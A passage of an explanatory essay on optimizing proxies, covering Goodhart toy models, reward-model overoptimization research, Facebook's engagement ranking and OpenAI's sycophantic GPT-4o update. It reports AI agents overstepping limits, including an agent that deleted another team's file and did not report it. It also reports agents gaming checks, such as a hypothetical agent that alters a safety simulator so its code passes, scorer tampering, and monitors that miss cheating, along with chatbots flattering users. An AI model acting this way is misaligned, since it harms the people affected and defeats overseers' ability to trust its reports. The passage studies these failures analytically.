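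A better reply concerns autonomy. The computer at RAND produced a list, and nothing happened unless Anne cooked it. Many machine-learning systems have to act on the world before anyone can see what they do. In a test by the AI safety firm Gray Swan, somebody asked an AI agent to free up space in a file store shared by several teams of programmers. No one had a chance to review its choices before it acted. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

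Defenders of the scenario also pointed out that the mistakes of modern systems are subtler. Anybody can see that 200 bouillon cubes are too many, but if Dantzig's data had overstated how filling lentils are by only a fifth, he would have eaten somewhat too many lentils for years without noticing.

The diet is also an unusually easy case because Dantzig wrote the model and ate the results, which few designers do. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, because they solved such models to get schedules for other people to follow. In New York, by contrast, downgrading crimes harmed victims and benefited police commanders, and the corrupted figures lasted for years. The commanders were optimizing by hand, so the historical record includes slow corrections as well as quick ones. The critic is right that people usually restrict a method that fails, but how soon they do so depends on who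 is harmed and whether the failure is visible.

### When a harder search still helps

Whether optimization pressure eventually does harm depends on how the proxy is wrong. Suppose a diner chooses among a number of restaurants, each with a true quality and a rating that equals the quality plus an error. The quality and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The diner picks the restaurant with the highest rating, so more restaurants to choose from means more optimization pressure.

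| Restaurants | Rating of the winner | True quality of the winner | True quality if one owner in 10,000 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | about 0 |

The rating is always twice the true quality, on average, because quality and error vary equally and so contribute equally to a high rating. If the error had four times the variance of the quality, quality would account for only a fifth of the rating. The gap between rating and quality grows from 1.09 to 3.44 as the search widens, so the diner will be more and more disappointed even though the food keeps getting better. If she could see the true quality, she could find a restaurant with a quality of 4.86 among a million, and choosing by rating gets her about 70% of that.

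The last column differs only in that one owner in 10,000 buys fake reviews, which add thousands of points to the rating, and some buy far more than others. The cheats are otherwise ordinary cooks. Among ten restaurants there is almost never a cheat, so fake reviews hardly affect the diner. Among a thousand there is a cheat about one time in ten. Among a million there are about a hundred, and the top-rated restaurant is the one that bought the most reviews. Its cooking is average, so the diner would have done as well by picking at random.

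A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values, though rare, are common enough to dominate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results of this kind for language models trained on a learned score. If the errors in the score are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value can rise without limit as optimization increases. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high score while being no more useful than it was before training. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original behaviour, but this does not prevent the failure, because occasional extreme answers are enough to raise the score.

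They then examined two open scoring models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is encouraging. But they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they warn that future scores may have heavier tails. The restaurant example shows why this matters, since the cheats were there from the start but the diner began to find them only when she searched widely.

### When a harder search does harm

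In the restaurant example, the proxy measured quality badly. A proxy can also measure one good thing perfectly and leave out another. Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between tested subjects (*a* hours) and everything else (*b* hours), and the true value of the week is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra hour of either then helps less than the one before. The school's rating counts only *a*.

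| Tested hours (*a*) | Other hours (*b*) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Starting from two tested hours, the school improves as it raises its rating, until the tested hours equal the hours for everything else. After that, each hour it moves does more harm than good, and beyond eight tested hours the school is worse off than when it began. In the last row, the pupils get 36 seconds a week of everything else. The rating rises in every row, so nobody who looks only at the rating could tell where moving more hours began to do harm.

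Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved that this is a general problem. In their model, people value several features of the world, resources are limited, and a machine pursues a proxy that leaves out at least one of those features. If the process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible level, because as long as any of it is left, the machine can convert it into something the proxy includes.

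This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest level may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add the condition that, roughly, going far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds and a neglected feature can fall far enough, the machine eventually makes things worse than any given level. The school example fits because the logarithm of *b* falls without limit as *b* approaches zero.

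The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks they chose the wrong condition. The condition excludes every scale of value that has a limit on how bad things can get, but proxies can fail on those scales too. Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee harm, because a required minimum may stop the optimization before it does harm. If the law requires the school to spend three hours on other subjects, the school maximizes its rating by teaching tested subjects for seven. The true value is then 3.04, which is below the best possible but above where the school started.

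Neth proposes two conditions instead. The weaker is that at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum in the best world people could reach. Maximizing the proxy will then miss that world, though it may still improve on the present. The stronger is that some missing feature is above its minimum now, and that any world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. A school with a three-hour floor meets only the weaker condition. With a one-hour floor it meets both, and ends at 2.20.

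This is more useful than a general warning about proxies because it gives people two questions to ask: what protects the things they don't measure, and how low could those things go? But Neth's results concern only the long run, and he points out that they don't show how soon the harm occurs. A school that stops at six tested hours never reaches the point of harm.

Someone can also change the proxy along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if a person regularly gives the machine a new proxy made of the features that matter most at the time, and the machine doesn't waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to react, or hinder them from changing its goal. Dantzig's diet was reviewed every day before supper. In the school, which starts with two tested hours, a head teacher who reviews the timetable after each hour moved will stop at five. If the school moves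 seven hours between reviews, it reaches nine tested hours, and the head finds it worse off than before.

Neth objects that anyone who could measure which features matter most would hardly need a proxy. He suggests a more modest rule: optimize until things start getting worse, then stop. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving, but people may be slow to notice when it isn't. Dantzig's bouillon tasted of brine at once, whereas the Skolts took about ten years to find out what the snowmobile had done to their herds.

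### A hundred steps

In both examples somebody was pushing in one direction, which is the main thing drift lacks. A simple calculation, which neither Winner nor Christiano uses, illustrates how much difference this makes. Suppose each new technology moves a community one unit up or down on a scale of something that matters to it, such as how equally its families own reindeer. If the direction is random, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and after 100 technologies the community will typically be about 10 units from where it began. If every technology moves it the same way, it will be 100 units away. After 10,000 technologies, the distance is typically about 100 units if the direction is random and 10,000 if it is always the same.

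Cases in between are probably more common. If each step has a 60% chance of going one way, the community moves about 20 units in 100 steps, and chance can still hide the trend. In 10,000 steps it moves about 2,000, give or take 100. Winner's stacked deck works the same way. A slight bias in which machines the researchers choose to develop is hard to see in any one machine, but in the end it matters more than anything else.

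The sum is a poor picture of drift in other respects. Technologies can affect one another's adoption, as at Sevettijärvi, where each snowmobile made the next purchase more likely. Steps also differ in size, and one large step can outweigh a hundred small ones. Most importantly, the sum measures distance rather than harm. Ten units may be enough to put a herder out of work, and a community that has drifted that far by accident may be no more able to return than one that somebody pushed there.

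Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar about machines. An agent that acts at random is useless but does little damage. Their example is an untrained humanoid robot, which will fall over and lie there. An agent that understands the world very well and pursues a fixed proxy does great damage unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Suppose a power company rewards a coding agent for having few outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because the grid shuts down to protect itself, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes.

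The engineers could forbid both tricks once they had seen them, much as Dantzig struck out the vinegar. Marklund and colleagues agree that no single bad outcome is inevitable, but argue that there are too many to list in advance, which the molasses illustrates on a small scale. They also prove Goldilocks' law, their name for the result that modest pressure on a suitable proxy leaves people better off than none, even if the proxy contains little information. The school likewise gained from its rating up to five hours.

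The weakest part of their argument is the assumption that an agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. If that were true, Dantzig could have learned nothing about hundreds of bouillon cubes from finding out that gallons of vinegar were bad for him. They relax the assumption by letting an agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that it would still need an impossibly large amount of information, but they still treat the groups as unrelated. Anne needed to see only a few bad menus to decide that the whole method was bad. An AI system that learned as well as she did would need far less information than the theorem implies, so the theorem is stronger evidence against fixed lists of rules than against systems that learn what people mean.

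### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments with language models can show which of these patterns occurs in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran an early one at OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers commonly train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, then optimize a language model to score highly on it. Collecting enough human judgements to check the result is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its output, then optimized answers to score highly on the smaller models.

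At first the large model's scores rose along with the small model's. With more optimization the small model's scores kept rising while the large model's began to fall. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one the small model scored highest, the gain in the large model's score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, α is how fast the gain grows at the start, and β is how fast the proxy goes wrong. The gain therefore peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers found the formula using *n* up to 1,000, and it still held at 60,000.

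If errors had behaved as in the first restaurant example, the true score would never have fallen. Gao and colleagues note this too, and conclude that either the errors had a different distribution or something other than noise contributed to the fall. Training the small reward models on more data reduced the damage. The larger of two language models didn't over-optimize more than the smaller one, as one might expect it to.

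In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found a limit on how much optimization is worth doing. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons judged by a much larger model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of *K* and log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how far the trained model may move from its starting point. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. More data helps, but slowly. If the law holds exactly, doubling a gain that took a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. They found that the process resembles picking the best of many draws from a bell curve using noisy comparisons, much like the diner and her ratings. They have not yet tested the law on human preferences.

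Developers can also repair the proxy as they go. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but that each successive round helps less. This is some evidence for Christiano's expectation that repairs work for a while, but it does not show that they eventually stop working.

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems exploit their proxies more. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), more capable agents have often found ways to score higher while doing worse at what their designers wanted. But in an experiment with a different method of training on preferences, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

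The researchers in these experiments optimized on purpose, while others now measure how often finished AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which began publishing results in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

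A range this wide suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models, and that they can reduce it greatly. This favours the critic who told the story of the vinegar. The rates may be too low, however, if agents cheat in ways that testers miss. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes its own cheating figures as lower bounds for this reason. The institute uses an automated monitor to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules forbid. The monitor can miss cheating that looks like honest work.

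Gray Swan keeps its test scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Like the NAEP in Texas, the tracker is harder to game as long as developers can't practise for it. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best rate in these tests, but an agent that cheated as rarely and worked on a million tasks a day would still cheat about 8,000 times a day, and people would have to find those cases among 992,000 honest ones.

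## Facebook's news feed: optimizing for engagement

Facebook's news feed used machine learning to optimize a social proxy years before anyone was testing AI agents for cheating. The feed is the personal list of posts people scroll through when they open Facebook. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, it took up most of the time that nearly three billion users spent there, and selling their attention to advertisers brought in nearly all of the company's $86 billion in revenue in 2020. Facebook wanted people to find their feeds worth reading. It could not observe that directly, so its software learned to predict the clicks, likes, comments and shares it could observe, known together as engagement.

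### How the ranking works

*How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan 2021), Facebook's own account of the process, follows an imaginary user called Juan. When Juan opens the app, the system takes about a second to choose and order his posts. It first collects what his friends, groups and favourite pages have posted since his last visit, along with some posts he missed earlier, usually more than a thousand in all. A simple model cuts these to about 500, and larger neural networks then estimate how likely Juan is to like, comment on or share each one. The system combines these estimates into a single score, puts the posts in order, and makes a few adjustments so that, for example, Juan doesn't get several videos in a row.

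In its simplest form, such a score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(comment) + *w*₃ × P(share)

P is the predicted probability of each action, and each weight *w* is the value the company places on that action. The models learn the probabilities from users' past behavior, but people at Facebook choose the weights. Lada and colleagues say the company also surveys users about which posts were worth their time and uses the answers when it combines the predictions.

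### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally produced posts. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice, since he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

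The documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained for the Wall Street Journal show a second motive. Likes, comments and reshares had all fallen during 2017, nobody at the company fully understood why, and some feared that users would eventually leave. The two motives were compatible. An employee explained in a training video that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

The company named its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without any text, earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Facebook then arranged feeds to bring about as many points as possible. With invented probabilities, and leaving out the multipliers, three posts in Juan's feed might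 compare like this:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a significant comment | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's photo of his dog | 30% | 0.5% | 0.45 |
| An article on viewing the Milky Way | 10% | 1% | 0.40 |
| A post insulting the party Juan votes for | 3% | 4% | 1.23 |

The insult appears first in Juan's feed, although he is ten times more likely to like the dog. A furious comment from him earns the same 30 points as a kind one.

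The change worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that time on the platform had fallen, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

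Publishers soon noticed which posts the feed promoted. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that one of the site's biggest successes was a list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying. The list drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it, while BuzzFeed's articles on animals and self-care had trouble finding readers. Peretti had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018. But Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and concluded that the heavy weight given to reshared posts was making angry voices louder.

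Political parties adapted too. Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team had gone from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that "you use what works". Politicians may find it convenient to blame the algorithm for their own attacks, and there is little independent evidence to check these accounts against. An outside firm found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months. But it started counting during the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the feed changed, so political anger may explain some of the rise.

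Up to this point, Winner's drift describes the case well. Nobody at Facebook wanted Polish politics to become more hostile, and the parties were pursuing their own goals. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. But drift doesn't explain why the side effects were mostly angry. Unlike a snowmobile's noise, angry posts served Facebook's goal, because they brought in the comments it was counting.

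### Repairs that used further measures

Facebook had already corrected one flawed proxy. Ranking by clicks had rewarded "clickbait", posts whose headlines promise more than the article delivers. In 2014 the company began to check how long people spent reading after they clicked, and clickbait became much rarer, according to HeraldNet's *You won’t believe what Facebook is changing now*. Checking reading time didn't help with passive video, which people do watch. The 2018 measure was partly meant to fix that, but it then needed fixing too.

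In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of reshared posts to people who don't follow the original author. His colleagues later focused on "downstream MSI", a part of the formula that favoured a post if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or reshare it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information slowed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to go further. By her account, he was willing to test the idea but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

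This is a clear case of reverse adaptation. The company had introduced MSI to measure whether people were connecting with one another. Two years later, its chief executive was judging a proposal to make the feed less harmful by whether it would lower MSI. Christiano's account fits this part equally well, because the company had started to use the measure to decide which improvements were acceptable.

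In August 2021, 28 months after the data scientist's first proposal, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on political posts or share them. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

The weight on the "angry" emoji was easier to change. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported in the Washington Post that Facebook counted each emoji reaction as worth five likes from 2017. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook eventually cut the weight of "angry" to zero, and *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that engagement did not suffer.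 Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* gives a more charitable account, in which engineers had to guess the value of a new signal and corrected the guess when they knew more. This seems fair, but the change also shows that some of the harm had not been increasing engagement.

Facebook rejected the Journal's reporting. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. Nick Clegg, the company's head of global affairs, complained of "cherry-picking" in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) and argued that a company can take research seriously without acting on every idea in it, because fixes have drawbacks too. He did not discuss the 2018 change specifically. Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* cautions that some posts on Facebook's internal network were much more credible than others,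 and that readers of the leaked documents usually can't tell whose posts they are reading. This is less of a problem with Stepanov's memo, because she led the team and was describing her own briefing.

Facebook was late and to some extent unwilling to fix its feed, but it had not reached the last stage of the 2019 scenario, in which people can no longer repair their proxies. Its engineers could still lower a weight or remove part of a formula, and the resistance they met came from an executive worried about a metric, not from the software. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Facebook made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the 2020 election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Some employees say the company later withdrew these safeguards for the sake of growth.

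### Switching the ranking off

Those emergency changes complicate the largest experiments on the feed, which took place during the same election. Academics designed the experiments with researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta could not censor the findings, and the academics had the final say over the text.

In the best-known of these experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The experiment lasted three months and, according to the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023), included 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than the control group. Facebook showed them 43% less uncivil content, but 15% more political content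 and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Their opinions, political knowledge and dislike of the other party did not detectably change.

Two companion experiments also found no effect on political attitudes. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%, which supports the internal warnings about reshares, but it also cut political news by more than half, and participants knew less about the news as a result. The other, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. These users saw less uncivil language and more posts from the other side, but their attitudes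 did not change on any of eight measures.

Bagchi and colleagues object that the control group in the chronological experiment was not using Facebook's normal feed. In Facebook's own data, the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around the time of the emergency changes, so the normal ranking may reduce untrustworthy content less than the experiment suggested. But untrustworthy content made up a 41% smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Even if the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, the normal ranking would have shown roughly a fifth less of it than the chronological feed, though the two studies define "untrustworthy" differently. The objection also slightly weakens the findings on attitudes, since they come from a comparison with an unusually strict version of the feed.

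### Ranking by something else

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed Twitter users to test the assumption that engagement reveals what people want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

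The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about the other party after reading them. People wanted to see the ranked tweets very slightly more than the newest ones (0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, even though they liked its choice of political tweets less.

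Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's tweets, about twenty per person, by how much that person wanted to see them. The new list was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Attacks on the other party were about as common as before. People's stated preferences were therefore also an imperfect proxy, although ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were rated equally removed much of the problem. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes the answers harder to learn from, and engagement still dominates their rankings. The gap Christiano describes between what is easy and what is hard to measure exists even within a company that is trying to use both.

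Newer experiments changed the ranking without a platform's help. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) had 9,386 people install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) for up to six months around the 2024 election. A control group kept the normal feeds. The others got one of five alternatives, such as a ranking that raised compassionate and well-reasoned posts and lowered insults and outrage, or a feed with added news from reliable sources of varied politics.

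Researchers often measure polarization by asking people to rate each party from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. Across the five alternatives, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points. In an earlier ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues changed the gap by 2.1 points by lowering the rank of polarizing posts. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 points a year, so a fall of 1.5 points is equal to about two and a half years of that increase.

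Only three of the experiment's ten main outcomes changed. Stray and colleagues found no effect on empathy for opponents, support for political violence, knowledge of the news or well-being. Taken separately, only two of the five alternatives reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly with the alternatives that added news or posts contradicting political stereotypes. A platform that made the same change might have a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people read social media on their phones.

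The results for time fit less well with the idea that engagement and social good must conflict. People with the altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X was trying to maximize time, it had not found the best way to do so, and it could have made its feed less hostile without reducing the time people spent there.

### Does the feed change its users?

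Defenders of the 2019 scenario have pointed to feeds as evidence that it has already begun, citing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who writes about the risks of AI. Russell argues that a system trained to maximize clicks can either find posts that a person will click on or change the person into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme views are more predictable, he says, so the system makes people extreme. He added that the system had destroyed the EU, NATO and democracy with 50 lines of code. That is plainly an exaggeration, but the mechanism he describes deserves a serious answer.

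A system would learn to change its users only if it got credit for what they do later, after it has changed them. The system that Lada and colleagues describe predicts how Juan will react to the posts available today, and a model trained only to make accurate predictions of this kind is not rewarded for altering him. However, companies also test versions of a feed against one another and keep the ones that bring people back. If one version happened to make its users more predictable and this kept them coming back, the company would choose it even though no person or software had planned that effect. In his reply to Ngo, Christiano made much the same point about people who choose among systems by their results.

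There is now good evidence that a feed can change people's political views. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random, for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

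Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left that feed. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political attitudes when they turned off Facebook's ranking, since by 2020 users had already built their lists of friends and pages while using the ranked feed. Another possibility is that the minority who had chosen the chronological feed were different kinds of people.

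None of this shows that feeds make people more predictable. Gauthier and colleagues did not measure predictability, and their findings fit Russell's theory poorly. His mechanism should push people on each side towards their own extreme, but opinions on X moved in one direction, mostly among Republicans and independents, and dislike of the other party did not change. Milli and colleagues' results can also be explained without the theory, because a ranking can exploit a taste for outrage that people already have. A proper test would keep two groups on different feeds for a year, then show both the same posts and see whose reactions were easier to predict.

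Feeds have most visibly changed the people who write the posts, such as the Polish party whose posts became 80% negative. An experiment on a few thousand readers can't detect this change, because the control group reads the same politicians as everyone else. Both Milli and colleagues and Stray and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The experiments measure the effect of changing one person's feed, and the effect of changing everybody's could be much larger. But Americans' dislike of the opposing party has been growing for about four decades, and Facebook is only about half that old, so feeds may have added to the trend but cannot have started it.

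## ChatGPT's flattering update: training on user approval

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users or praise them more than the facts justify. OpenAI started withdrawing the update after four days. Facebook, which had a problem with much the same cause, took 28 months to get from a data scientist's proposal about reshared posts to wider tests of a similar idea.

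OpenAI explained the episode twice. In the first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, found this rather thin, but thought it notable that the company had published anything at all. OpenAI gave much more detail on 2 May, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### One more reward

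To update a model, OpenAI first trains it on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI decides how much weight each signal gets.

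For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of each user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, a woman asks whether to spend her savings on opening a café. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals.

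| Weight on thumbs | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Suppose two separate changes each move 20% of the weight to the thumbs signal. An engineer who tests either change alone will find that the candid answer still scores higher. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, and training then makes it increasingly common. The real changes were more varied, and OpenAI has not said how much each contributed.

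### Good numbers and a bad feeling

Before a release, OpenAI runs the new model on fixed sets of questions, tests it for safety and asks experienced staff to chat with it. In an A/B test, it also gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people who still have the old one.

In April the results on the fixed questions generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. The safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users, a group that doesn't include people who just want praise for their plans. The A/B test suggested that people liked the new model.

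The A/B test was likely to favour the update. It relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers and how they use the product, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. Teachers in Texas had no reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, so it could reveal that the state scores were inflated. OpenAI, however, was checking its model with something close to the measure it had trained it on.

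Some of the staff who had chatted with the model said it felt slightly off, and some disliked the change in its tone and style. None of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI trusted its good numbers over these vague doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision. It is easier to criticise in hindsight, though, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

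The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, invite volunteers to try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. The most important promise was to block a launch over a model's behaviour, including its personality, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence against the model is a tester's judgement about something they can't measure. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI does this, because they wouldn't see a blocked launch.

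OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities. Offering that choice may work against the other changes, because if people tend to approve of flattery, some will pick the personality that flatters them.

### Approval as a proxy for help

A thumbs-up is a proxy for whether an answer helped, and for some questions it is a good one. A programmer who asks for code that then fails is right to press thumbs-down. But a man who asks whether to quit his job and sell his paintings can rate the answer within a minute, and he won't know for a year whether the advice was good. By then he is unlikely to go back and correct his rating.

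OpenAI said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that it hadn't made such use a primary focus. So the proxy probably got worse partly because people's questions changed, regardless of how much weight OpenAI gave it. This part of the story fits Winner's idea of drift well, because people gradually turned a general-purpose tool into a counsellor, which nobody at the company seems to have planned.

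Drift doesn't explain the flattery itself, because flattery won the approval that OpenAI was training for, much as angry posts brought Facebook comments. OpenAI did not intend the flattery, though, and its Model Spec discourages it. In its first account, the company described such problems as possible "unintended side effects" of good qualities like being supportive.

The first pair in Christiano's 2019 list of easy and hard goals is "Persuading me, vs. helping me figure out what's true." A developer can quickly check whether a user is persuaded, but must know the truth to check whether the user has found it. Sycophancy is the easiest kind of persuasion, because the user already holds the view. Another pair, reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge, fits sycophancy even better. Someone who asks whether he was right to shout at his brother, and hears that his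 feelings were valid, will feel surer of himself without having learned anything about his brother.

### What agreeable chatbots do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy in personal advice. Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether a model would agree with a false statement, for example that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues measured how often a model endorsed what the user had done. A chatbot can flatter a user while contradicting him, for example by telling someone who thinks he did something wrong that he did what was right for him.

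Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on three sets of messages. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48% more often. This seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be at fault, but the models cleared them in 51% of the posts. The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of these.

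One writer on the forum had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply was that the park had no bins because visitors should take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o replied, "Your intention to clean up after yourselves is commendable", and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

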